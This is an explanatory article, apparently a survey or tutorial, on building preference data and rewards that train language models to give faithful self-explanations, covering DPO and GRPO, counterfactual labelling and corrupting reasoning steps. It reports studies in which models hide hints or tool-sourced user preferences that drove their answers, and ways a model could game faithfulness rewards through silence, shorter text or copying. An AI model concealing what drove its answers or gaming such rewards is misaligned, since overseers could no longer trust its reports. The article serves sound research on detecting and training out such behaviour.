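# Building preference data for faithfulness and other properties that graders cannot see

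## Why a grader cannot see faithfulness in the text

Preference data record which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models train on many such comparisons to make responses more helpful, more accurate or less offensive. The grader, usually a person or another model standing in for one, reads both responses and picks one. This works only for qualities that a reader can judge from the text. A *latent property* is one that depends on the computation behind an output and that no reader can judge from the text alone. Faithfulness is a latent property because an explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what drove the model's answer.

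A *self-explanation* is an explanation that a model writes for its own answer, either before or after giving it. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. These steps can shape the answer because a language model produces text piece by piece, using everything it has written so far. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) note in *Truthful or Fabricated?* that the steps often improve the answer and that people use them to judge how far to trust it. A model can also write its explanation afterwards, when the answer is already fixed.

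### How a preference enters training

The simplest way to change a model's behavior is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which developers gather good responses and train the model to reproduce them. But good responses take a lot of work to write, and telling which of two responses is better is often easier. A *preference pair* holds two responses to one prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. From many such pairs, developers can train a *reward model*, which gives any response a score, and then use reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high-scoring responses. They usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a grader prefers one response to another is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference between their scores.

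Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the pairs without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning of this kind normally carries a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage. Under that penalty, a reward and the model that best satisfies it determine each other. The reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ equals $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. A preference depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which for a single pair is:

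$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty against drift. The function $h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ measures how much more probable a response is under the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, than under the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training minimizes the average loss over all pairs. Lowering the loss makes the chosen text more probable relative to the rejected text.

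For each prompt, the expression contains two texts, their order, and the probabilities that two models assign to them. It has no term for how either text was produced. If one explanation is faithful and the other is not, that difference can affect training only through which text is used as $y_w$. At the first update, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$ whichever text is chosen. Swapping the texts then only reverses the direction of the update. Each pair therefore carries one bit about the latent property, and someone has to get that bit from a source other than the text.

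*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that uses scores instead of pairs. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and each receives a score. The algorithm then normalizes the scores by the group's mean and standard deviation, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the normalized values are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the update favors the first two. If the four explanations differ only in faithfulness and the grader cannot detect the difference, they all get the same score. Each score then equals the mean, so the update favors none of them.

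### Faithful is not the same as convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and later work relies on this distinction. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning behind the prediction. An explanation can have either without the other, and the dangerous kind is plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning.

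An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People using it would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its predictions.

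From this they conclude that human judgment has no place in evaluating faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also conclude, for similar reasons, that there is no way to obtain supervision for the problem. The first conclusion holds up well, but the second was too pessimistic, because experiments can provide supervision. If deleting a sentence from the prompt changes the answer, the sentence had an influence, whether or not anyone understands the network. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) defends this inference, arguing that a change in the output after a change in the input shows that the model's reasoning depends on that input in that context. This dependence is only a small part of the reasoning, but knowing it may be enough to rank two explanations.

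Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree rather than as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find a case where it departs from the model's reasoning. Judging by degree suits preference training, since each pair only requires deciding which explanation is more faithful.

### Two models that write the same words

Suppose a developer gives two models a hard algebra problem, and the prompt accidentally includes the answer key. Both models write the same six lines of correct algebra and the same final answer, 17. The first model worked the problem. The second would have answered 23 without the key, but it copied 17 and wrote algebra to go with it, so only the first model's explanation is faithful.

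A grader who sees only the prompt and the response gets the same input for both responses, so the two scores must be equal, or have the same distribution if the grader is a little random. A more careful reader, a longer rubric or a stronger judge model makes no difference, because the text is identical. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) writes a faithfulness score as $\mathcal{F}(x, y, \varepsilon, M)$, a function of the input, the answer, the explanation and the model. A text-only grader has the first three but lacks $M$.

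An admission in the text would not show whether a response is faithful. Two models could produce the same response, including the sentence "I took this from the key", when one took its answer from the key and the other worked the problem and added the sentence anyway.

This argument works only with two different models. For a single model with fixed weights, the prompt and response together determine the internal activations, and therefore whether the explanation is faithful. With enough labeled examples from that model, a grader could learn which kinds of text tend to accompany unfaithful explanations and do better than chance. But those patterns would be specific to that model, and training produces a different one. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about labels. A word that influences one model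 may be irrelevant to another, so faithfulness labels computed for one model can't be reused for others.

The argument also concerns a grader who looks at one response at a time. If the key is removed and both models are asked again, one answers 17 and the other 23. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, see this as part of a general pattern in which standard training objectives score each response separately, while many failures exist only in the relation between responses to related prompts. For example, a model that changes its answers to match the user's opinions may look coherent in any one conversation. They propose scoring groups of responses together, with a function such as $\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)$ that is high when the two answers stand in the right relation. The judge may still read only text, but it compares responses to prompts that were chosen so that the comparison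 isolates a cause.

Hidden influence of this kind is common in practice. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, gave two reasoning models difficult multiple-choice questions with hints, and kept only the cases where adding the hint changed the answer. Four language models then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. These judgments were useful because the experiment had already established that the hint had an effect. From the transcripts alone, the judges could have reported whether the hint came up, but not whether it affected the answer.

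### Naming the cause and depending on the reasoning

In the algebra example, the copying model's explanation leaves out the key that determined its answer, and the answer does not depend on the algebra it wrote. The explanation therefore fails both of Siegel and colleagues' criteria. *Explanatory faithfulness* requires an explanation to reflect the model's decision-making, and *causal faithfulness* also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning. The added requirement makes sense only when the explanation comes before the answer, so it applies to a chain of thought and not to an explanation written afterwards.

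A model's reasoning can meet either criterion without meeting the other. A model that answers 17 and then writes "I copied this from the key" has named the cause correctly, but the sentence came too late to affect the answer. A model might also use the key to choose algebraic steps that lead to 17, then calculate its answer from those steps. Changing a step would change the answer, so the answer does depend on the reasoning, but the text never mentions the key.

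Jia and colleagues describe an answer's dependence on the reasoning in terms of two routes that information can take: from the prompt through the chain of thought to the answer, or directly from the prompt to the answer. They break faithfulness into three requirements. The reasoning should contain enough to determine the answer, the prompt should add nothing further about the answer once the reasoning is known, and changing the reasoning should change the answer. A chain of thought can meet some of these and fail others. The last requirement is the hardest for a reader to check, because it means altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

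Siegel and colleagues give two reasons for measuring the criteria separately. First, as models grow more capable, they can solve more tasks without writing anything down, and any amount of pressure may then fail to make the answer depend on the text. Second, an answer can depend on reasoning that isn't informative, because a model could come to use words differently from people, even as a hidden code. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) surveys earlier work that fits the first reason. Reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

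### Statements and what the model represents as true

Honesty is also a latent property, because it depends on whether a statement matches what the model internally represents as true. Two models can both write "the bridge is safe" when one represents the bridge as safe and the other represents it as unsafe. A grader who sees only that sentence cannot tell which model is being honest.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. It scores accuracy by comparing the model's belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing that belief with what the model says under pressure to lie. A false statement can therefore be honest if the model believes it. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate on this benchmark but not reliably more honest. The benchmark infers the model's belief from its answer to a prompt designed to elicit it, so the honesty score depends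 on whether that answer reveals what the model represents. An honesty label, like a faithfulness label, therefore depends on how good the measurement is.

### Wrong labels, and right labels that do not help

Training can miss the property even after a developer has measured it and built the pairs. The clearest account of how this happens comes from work on honesty. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Someone might swap the diamond or tamper with the camera, so that the footage looks fine but the system's internal model of the situation contains the truth. The developers want a "reporter" that answers questions from that internal model, and they train it on simple scenarios in which people can be confident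 of the right answer.

Two reporters would do well in this training. One translates the system's internal model into human terms, and the other reports what a person would believe after watching the footage. If the people labeling the data make a mistake, the second reporter fits the labels better because it reproduces the mistake. Better measurement fixes wrong labels, but Christiano and colleagues point out that the trouble remains when every label is right. The two reporters then give identical answers on all the training data and have identical loss. Their answers differ only later, when someone tampers with the camera in a way that people cannot detect.

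*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves this formally. No training strategy whose feedback depends only on an agent's behavior is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct during training, because an agent that simulates the evaluation earns the same feedback as an honest one. Correct labels alone therefore don't guarantee that a model has learned the property. The theorem does not establish whether training will produce the simulator, or how often. Real training procedures favor some solutions over others, and they may favor honesty.

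The theorem is about honesty, but its reasoning applies to any property that has an imitation with the same score on the training data. For faithfulness, the imitation is likely to be a *textual proxy*, a feature of the text that correlates with the label in the training data but is not the property itself. Suppose a developer has 2,000 correctly labeled pairs, and the faithful explanation is the shorter one in nearly all of them. Training with DPO can then lower the loss by making short explanations more probable. Adding pairs in which the faithful explanation is longer would help correct this, but adding more pairs like the original 2,000 would not.

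Length is a concern because training for faithfulness can change it. Cheah and colleagues trained models with GRPO to mention an inserted word or opinion exactly when it had changed the answer, and the models' explanations became systematically shorter. They interpret this as caution, since a model that writes less has fewer chances to mention something irrelevant. They also checked whether the models had started copying the prompt to mention the right word, and found no significant increase in copying.

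Rafailov and colleagues show that the DPO update gives a pair more weight the more the model's current ranking disagrees with the label. This concentrates training on the model's mistakes when the labels are correct, but if a label is reversed, a model that ranks the pair correctly gets a strong push in the wrong direction.

### Three ways to a better score

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes faithfulness as a relation between how information moves through the model's internal states and how the written reasoning expresses that information. A change to either can therefore improve faithfulness.

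The explanation can change to fit the computation. In the algebra example, the model still copies from the key but starts to mention it. Pres and colleagues call an objective of this kind "self-description". In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) tested a version of it in isolation. They trained a model with DPO on explanations ranked by a measured score. In one set-up, the original model kept making the decisions and the trained model only explained them, so changes in the decisions could not account for any gain.

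The computation can also change to fit the explanation. The model still presents its algebra as the source of the answer, and this is now true because the model has stopped copying. Pres and colleagues describe a similar change, self-alignment, which brings a model's behavior into line with its own descriptions of that behavior. Jia and colleagues work on the computation directly. One of their methods stops training from reinforcing the direct connections between the prompt and the answer, so that it reinforces only the route through the chain of thought. Their results also show that the explanation and the computation can change together, since shortcuts became more visible in the reasoning and, in some settings, wrong hints swayed the models less.

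The model can instead adopt a textual proxy, which brings its explanation and its computation no closer together. For example, it might mention the key whenever the prompt contains one. If the key drives the answer in most of the test cases, that habit scores well, even though the model mentions the key whether or not it drove the answer in a particular case. Pres and colleagues warn of a related problem, in which a model satisfies a consistency measure by becoming so cautious that it never commits to anything it could contradict.

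The change a developer should want depends on the purpose. A mathematics tutor that stops copying is better than one that copies and admits it. An auditor studying how a deployed model makes its decisions needs the explanations to change and the decisions to stay the same; otherwise the audit describes a different model from the one in use. A single faithfulness score can rise by the same amount in all three cases, so telling them apart takes further tests, such as checking whether the model's answers have changed as well as its explanations.

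## Labelling explanations by changing the input

The most direct way to find out whether something in a prompt affected a model's answer is to change it and ask again. Cheah and colleagues give the example of asking a model whether Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report in order to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose the model picks "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the prompt says Jordan *secretly* stayed late. The prompts differ only in that word, so if we ignore randomness for now, the word changed the answer, and a faithful explanation would mention the secrecy.

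The full procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a change, such as a word to insert or an opinion to add.
2. Run the model on the original prompt and record its answer.
3. Make the change, run the model again in a fresh context, and record the new answer and explanation.
4. Set *influence* to 1 if the two answers differ and to 0 if they match.
5. Set *mention* to 1 if the new explanation cites the change and to 0 if it does not.
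6. Label the explanation faithful if influence and mention agree.

An explanation can therefore get the label by leaving the word out, provided the word made no difference. To build a preference pair, a developer can sample several explanations for the same changed prompt and the same answer, then take one that mentions the change and one that does not. The chosen response is the one that mentions the change if the change influenced the answer, and the other one if it did not.

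### What to change

Siegel and colleagues inserted a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. Random words are easy to produce and follow no template that a model could learn to recognize. But most of them make no difference to the answer, and many turn the sentence into nonsense. A nonsensical word might change the answer only by making the question hard to understand, and an explanation might mention it only because it is odd. Siegel and colleagues tried 20 words at each of four positions and kept the 20% that a language model judged most sensible. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, read sentences that had passed a filter this loose, found many still highly unnatural, and kept only the top 5% instead. Cheah and colleagues asked a helper model whether each altered sentence still sounded natural and kept the best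 candidate, but at least one unnatural phrase remained in their prompts: "give directions in an tutorially organized fashion".

An added opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", is closer to the failures that developers worry about. Cheah and colleagues attribute the opinion to the user, a friend, a colleague or someone similar, and always make it wrong. An opinion also points to a particular answer, so an experimenter can ignore changes to any other answer. *CRoS* (2026) uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and counts only switches to the wrong answer that the hint suggests. Its questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to guess that answer by chance. However, added opinions tend to follow a template, and a model could learn to comment on any sentence that begins "My teacher believes".

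The change can also be a deletion. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) takes prompts that already contain a cue, removes it, and trains the model to state whether and how its answer would change. This suits prompts from real use, where the cue of interest is already in the text.

### Answers that change by themselves

Language models usually choose each word at random according to the probabilities they assign, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a question has two options and the model picks the first 80% of the time, with or without the inserted word. The word has no influence at all. Yet two single draws, one from each prompt, will differ with probability

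$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32.$$

About 320 of 1,000 such questions would get an influence label of 1, and training would then reward the model for citing a word that had no effect. Counting only switches from the first option to the second, as one would for an opinion that favors the second, halves the error rate to 16%.

The same noise can be mistaken for the effect of a hint toward the correct answer. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026), for example, Llama 3.1 8B answered a problem wrongly without a hint and correctly with one. The hint may have caused the change, but one sample from each condition is weak evidence that it did. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time will fail it 40% of the time, and an experimenter who sees only one failed attempt may conclude that the model can't solve it.

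One remedy is to set the temperature to 0, so that the model always takes the most probable next word. Siegel and colleagues do this in both papers, and Cheah and colleagues do it when they compute their labels. In principle, the same prompt then gives the same answer. But users normally receive sampled answers, so the labels describe slightly different behavior from what users see. The flip is also a crude measure of influence. As Siegel and colleagues point out, it counts a word as influential if it moves an option's probability from 49% to 51%, but not if it moves it from 1% to 49%.

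Repeated draws help with both problems. If the experimenter takes the majority answer from five draws on each prompt, the false-flip rate in the example falls from 32% to about 11%, and with fifteen draws it falls below 1%. Majorities don't help when the model is evenly split, because the winner is then random however many draws there are. It is better to compare how often the model gives an answer with and without the change. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, asked each question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without, and counted the hint as effective if it raised the rate of the hinted answer by more than 10 percentage points. For the 80–20 model, chance alone would produce a rise that large about 3% of the time. Labelling 6,000 prompts this way takes 1.2 million answers.

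Where the developer has access to the model's probabilities, there is a cheaper option, which is to measure how far the whole distribution over answers moves. Siegel and colleagues use the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the model's probabilities for each answer $x$ before and after the change. With two options, the move from 49% to 51% scores 0.02 and the move from 1% to 49% scores 0.48, so the larger move correctly gets the higher score. This works best when the model answers first and explains afterwards. If it reasons first, its probabilities depend on the one chain of thought it wrote, and Siegel and colleagues (2025) found that models are then usually more confident, with fewer changes of intermediate size. It would still be necessary to average over several chains of thought.

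### From labels to a score

An older measure, the Counterfactual Test, counts only how often explanations mention the changes that influenced the model's answer, so a model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole prompt. Siegel and colleagues found a milder form of this in Llama 2 70B. When it answered before explaining, it left out influential words less often on ECQA, which contains commonsense questions, than on e-SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another (24.1% against 29.3%). But its ECQA explanations copied so much of the prompt that they mentioned words with no influence almost as often as influential ones.

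They therefore proposed the *Correlational Counterfactual Test*, which is the correlation between how far each change moved the probabilities and whether the explanation mentioned the change. The same model scored 0.083 on ECQA and 0.411 on e-SNLI. The 2025 paper simplifies the test by replacing the distance with whether the answer flipped, and calls this version the phi-CCT. It also proves that neither version gives a positive expected score to a model if what its explanations mention is unrelated to what influenced its answers. The phi-CCT accounts for 92% of the variance in the original test. Using the cruder measure therefore loses little when results are averaged over a dataset, but the label for a single preference pair depends entirely on that one flip.

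The following table shows invented results for 100 changed prompts.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Answer unchanged | 5 | 65 | 70 |

The correlation is

$$\phi = \frac{20 \times 65 - 10 \times 5}{\sqrt{30 \times 70 \times 25 \times 75}} \approx 0.63.$$

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response, but a correlation can only be computed over a set of responses. Cheah and colleagues give each explanation a reward of 1 if influence and mention agree and 0 if they don't. The mean reward here is 0.85. A model that never mentions anything would average 0.70, because mentioning nothing is correct for 70 of the prompts. Its correlation is undefined because its mentions never vary, and is conventionally treated as zero.

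Never mentioning the inserted words earns an even higher reward when those words rarely change the answer. In the 2025 experiments, only 1.4% of inserted words changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE, a dataset about which of two sentences violates common sense. Suppose the model in the table still mentioned two-thirds of the influential words and one in fourteen of the others. If 1.4% of words were influential, its mean reward would be 0.925, while the silent model would earn 0.986. Training on such data would teach the better explainer to stop mentioning inserted words. The correlation would also fall from 0.63 to about 0.26, even though the model's behaviour had not changed. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) notes the same problem with a score that counts every unchanged answer as a success, and separately reports the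 mention rate among the answers that changed.

The remedy for training is to balance the data. Cheah and colleagues kept inserting words until they had enough examples of the rarer outcome, then randomly discarded examples of the more common one until the two were equal in number. Constant silence and constant mention now both score 0.5, and the explainer in the table scores 0.80. The drawback is that a model trained on balanced data may learn to expect an influence half the time. If the explainer kept mentioning influential and harmless changes at the same rates as before, about 90% of its mentions would be correct on balanced data, but only about 12% would be correct where 1.4% of changes matter. A developer should therefore report both rates, since neither depends on how many of the changes are influential. Siegel and colleagues combine them in a measure called F-AUROC. They request explanations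 of several lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive, and calculate how well mentions separate influential changes from harmless ones across those lengths.

### Training on the labels

Cheah and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B on e-SNLI and Social IQa, a set of questions about everyday social situations. They held back ComVE and StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, to test whether the effect carried over. Each training run used 6,000 prompts and one kind of change, either random words or opinions.

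For each changed prompt, the model wrote 16 explanations of the answer it had already given. GRPO then updated the model on the explanations only. All 16 have the same influence label, so within a group the reward depends only on whether an explanation mentions the change. If the change had an influence and four of the 16 explanations mention it, those four score 1 and the other twelve 0. After normalization, these scores become +1.73 and −0.58, so the update favors mentioning the change. If the change had no influence, the signs reverse.

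The correlations between influence and mention were as follows, with each model tested on the kind of change it was trained on.

| Change | Model | Test set, before | Test set, after | Held-out datasets, before | Held-out datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Llama | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Random words | Qwen | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Opinions | Llama | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
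| Opinions | Qwen | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

Training clearly worked on new prompts from the training datasets. Cheah and colleagues also describe generalization to the held-out datasets as effective, but this claim rests mostly on Qwen's score of 0.691. Both models did poorly with random words on the held-out datasets, and those scores have margins of error of about 0.07. It is unclear why Qwen did better on the held-out datasets than on the training datasets.

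Training on one kind of change transferred little to the other. Llama trained on opinions scored 0.178 on random words, up from 0.048, while Qwen trained on opinions did not improve on words. Llama trained on words scored only 0.057 on opinions. The paper's text describes the 0.178 as transfer from words to opinions, which the results table does not support, and suggests that Llama learned a general rule linking influence to disclosure. If either model had learned such a rule, we would expect much more transfer.

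A second experiment used supervised fine-tuning on a simpler task, in which the model answered only "Yes" or "No" to whether the change had altered its decision. On the test sets, the correlation between Qwen's replies and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for words and from −0.049 to 0.592 for opinions. But when asked to explain their answers, models trained this way still failed to mention the influences they could detect, and often wrote that the word did not affect the decision. Their predictions may not involve much introspection, since a model could learn from the labels which words tend to change answers.

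A model could game this reward by copying the prompt or by writing very little. Cheah and colleagues found no significant rise in copying, but the explanations got shorter, particularly where the model did not mention the change to the input.

These checks don't rule out explanations that mention the inserted word without giving it as a reason, as one of the paper's examples shows. When "tutorially" was inserted into the option about giving directions in an organized fashion, Llama switched away from that option. The trained model's explanation says only that Remy, the person in the question, would not worry about organizing the directions in a "tutorially" fashion. It never indicates that the word made the option less attractive. The reward was still 1, because the label records only whether a detector finds a form of the inserted word. The detector can also miss paraphrases.

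Siegel and colleagues had warned of such results in 2025. They wrote that a model might learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, or to be faithful except when people would disapprove of its real reasons. Cheah and colleagues computed their labels only once, from the untrained model, so they caution that some of the improvement may come from the models' answers drifting toward the old labels.

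### Is silence unfaithful?

The procedure treats an explanation as unfaithful if it omits a cue that changed the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) objects that such an explanation may be merely incomplete, because a network's computation involves so many factors at once that any readable account has to leave most of them out. The title is a reply to an early version of *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which argues that a chain of thought is not sufficient for interpretability without further verification. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Barez and colleagues would keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all of them are faithful.

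Zaman and Srivastava first reproduced the usual finding that chains of thought often omit a hint they followed. In three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought that followed a hint did not mention it. They then sampled 128 responses per question and calculated *faithful@k*, the chance that at least one of $k$ hint-following responses mentions the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, *faithful@k* reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at $k = 16$ but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. They take the rise as evidence that the model could report the hint and often left it out for lack of space.

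This is weaker evidence than it looks. If each response independently mentions the hint with probability $q$, then faithful@k equals $1 - (1-q)^k$, which rises with $k$ for any $q$ between 0 and 1. A mention rate of 13% gives 0.89 at $k = 16$. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random mentions would have produced similar growth for every kind of hint, whereas the curves for two other kinds stayed nearly flat. But random mentions also give a nearly flat curve when $q$ is close to zero.

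The measure is more useful for planning training. With 16 explanations per prompt, faithful@16 is the chance that at least one mentions the hint and can serve as the chosen response. When it is near zero, as it was for hints hidden in the prompt's metadata, none of the explanations in nearly every group would mention the hint. They would all get the same reward, so GRPO would have nothing to reinforce.

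Their other main argument is that the hint takes effect partly through the chain of thought, which does more than justify an answer already chosen. They put a chain of thought written under the hint into a prompt without the hint, and measured how much more probable the hinted answer became. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this probability rose in every small model and dataset they tried, although none of these chains of thought mentioned the hint. Macar and colleagues found much the same when they transplanted longer and longer portions of hinted reasoning. The hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. The hinted model also wrote "Wait", a common sign of reconsidering, 30% less often.

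These experiments show that the answer can depend on the reasoning even when the reasoning doesn't name the cue, but not that the reasoning tells a reader why the model answered as it did. A reader still can't tell from the text whether the professor's opinion swayed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava are right that one omission does not make the whole explanation false, so "did not report this cue" is a more accurate label than "unfaithful". That label may be enough to rank a preference pair. If two explanations differ only in whether they report an influential cue, the one that reports it is better. But if that explanation gets everything else wrong, ranking by the label may favor the worse explanation. A reward based on whether another model can predict behavior from the explanation might catch the mistake.

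Some evidence suggests that findings from hint experiments apply beyond their artificial set-up. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recognize cases where a hint changed the model's answer but the model didn't mention it. In some settings, these probes also detected unfaithfulness that human annotators had marked in ordinary reasoning. Probes trained on reasoning that a model had been instructed to write after giving its answer did not detect this unfaithfulness.

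### The kind and place of the cue

How often models mention a cue depends heavily on the type of cue. In *Lie to Me* (2026), reasoning models that were influenced by a hint acknowledged it in 79.4% of cases when it was presented as illicitly obtained information, 53.9% when it was a user's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a consistency hint, which appeals to an earlier answer. The rate also varies between models. These reasoning models acknowledged hints in metadata in 69.9% of cases, while the small models tested by Zaman and Srivastava almost never mentioned them.

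Where the model encounters the cue also matters. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings or ethical outlook. The same text appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's email. It was either an explicit summary of the preference or raw emails or browsing history from which the model had to infer it. The models then answered questions where the preference could matter, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees.

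Gema and colleagues required more than a mention of the cue. Among answers that followed the preference, they counted how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to it. This test would exclude an explanation that merely repeats the cue, as Llama's did with "tutorially". Their influence label is looser, however, because they kept cases where the model took no firm position without the cue. In some of those cases, the answer given with the cue could have matched the preference by chance.

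All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when it was implicit than when it was explicit. The gap between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. These rates don't show how often the models followed the preference, so Gema and colleagues also measured the share of all cued answers in which the model followed the preference without saying so. In every model, this share was 3 to 21 points higher for tool cues than for cues in the user's message.

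Preference pairs built only from opinions in the user's message would omit the cases where these models disclosed least. Cheah and colleagues found little transfer between words and opinions, so a developer can't assume that training on one placement will fix the other. Instructions can't reliably replace training data either. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source, the gap in undisclosed influence narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In the three Qwen models, it narrowed mostly because they began disclosing less about cues in the user's message.

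## Labelling reasoning by altering its steps

Changing the prompt shows whether a cue influenced the answer, but not whether the answer depended on the model's written reasoning. An experimenter can test that by keeping the prompt fixed and altering the reasoning. Suppose a model reasons that Alice has 3 apples, Bob gives her 2 more, and 3 + 2 = 5. The experimenter changes the second step so that Bob gives her 4 apples, then lets the model continue. If the model now answers 7, it used the step, but if it still answers 5, the number probably came from the question and the step made no difference. By this test, reasoning is causally faithful if corrupting it changes the answer.

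### Four ways to corrupt a chain of thought

Most later work adapts four tests that Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Expected result if the model uses what the reasoning says |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short and asks for the answer | The answer often changes |
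| Adding mistakes | Puts an error into one step and lets the model write the rest | The answer often changes |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning so far and lets the model write the rest | Accuracy stays the same |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with a row of dots | Accuracy is no better than with no reasoning |

Unlike the other alterations, paraphrasing the steps should not change a faithful model's answer. If it lowers accuracy, the original wording might have carried information that a reader couldn't see. The filler test checks whether the model benefits only from the extra computation that a longer text allows.

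Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's answers with and without reasoning differed more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. On the easiest of these three, the model scored 96% either way, so it had little need for the reasoning. Filler in place of reasoning did not improve accuracy over answering immediately, and paraphrasing the reasoning barely lowered accuracy. Lanham and colleagues present each test as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, but they had no independent record of the model's real reasoning to check the tests against.

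Their results describe whole datasets, but building a preference pair requires judging individual pieces of reasoning. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) adapts three of the tests for this purpose. In its filler test, for example, the reasoning after step 3 counts as unfaithful if replacing all of it with filler leaves the answer unchanged. In a simpler version, Zaman and Srivastava replace the whole chain of thought with a single "..." and count the original as faithful if the answer changes.

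A finer measure tracks the probability of the answer as the model sees more of its reasoning. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, define the *causal importance of reasoning* (CIR) as

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of the final answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two probabilities differ. CIR is near zero if the answer was as likely before the reasoning as after it. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) applies a similar idea to single steps, scoring each by how much intervening on it changes the model's confidence in the answer.

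### How FRIT builds a pair

Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025), in *FRIT*, turned the mistake test into a source of preference pairs. The name stands for Faithful Reasoning via Intervention Training. The model first writes a preliminary chain of thought in numbered steps, and a program then works through them in order:

1. **Pick a replacement fact.** The program searches 250,000 facts from Wikidata and 100,000 arithmetic facts, which it has grouped by similarity of meaning. It finds the group closest to the step and takes the fact with the median similarity.
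2. **Rewrite the fact.** A language model rewords it in the style of the original step, so that style does not give the replacement away.
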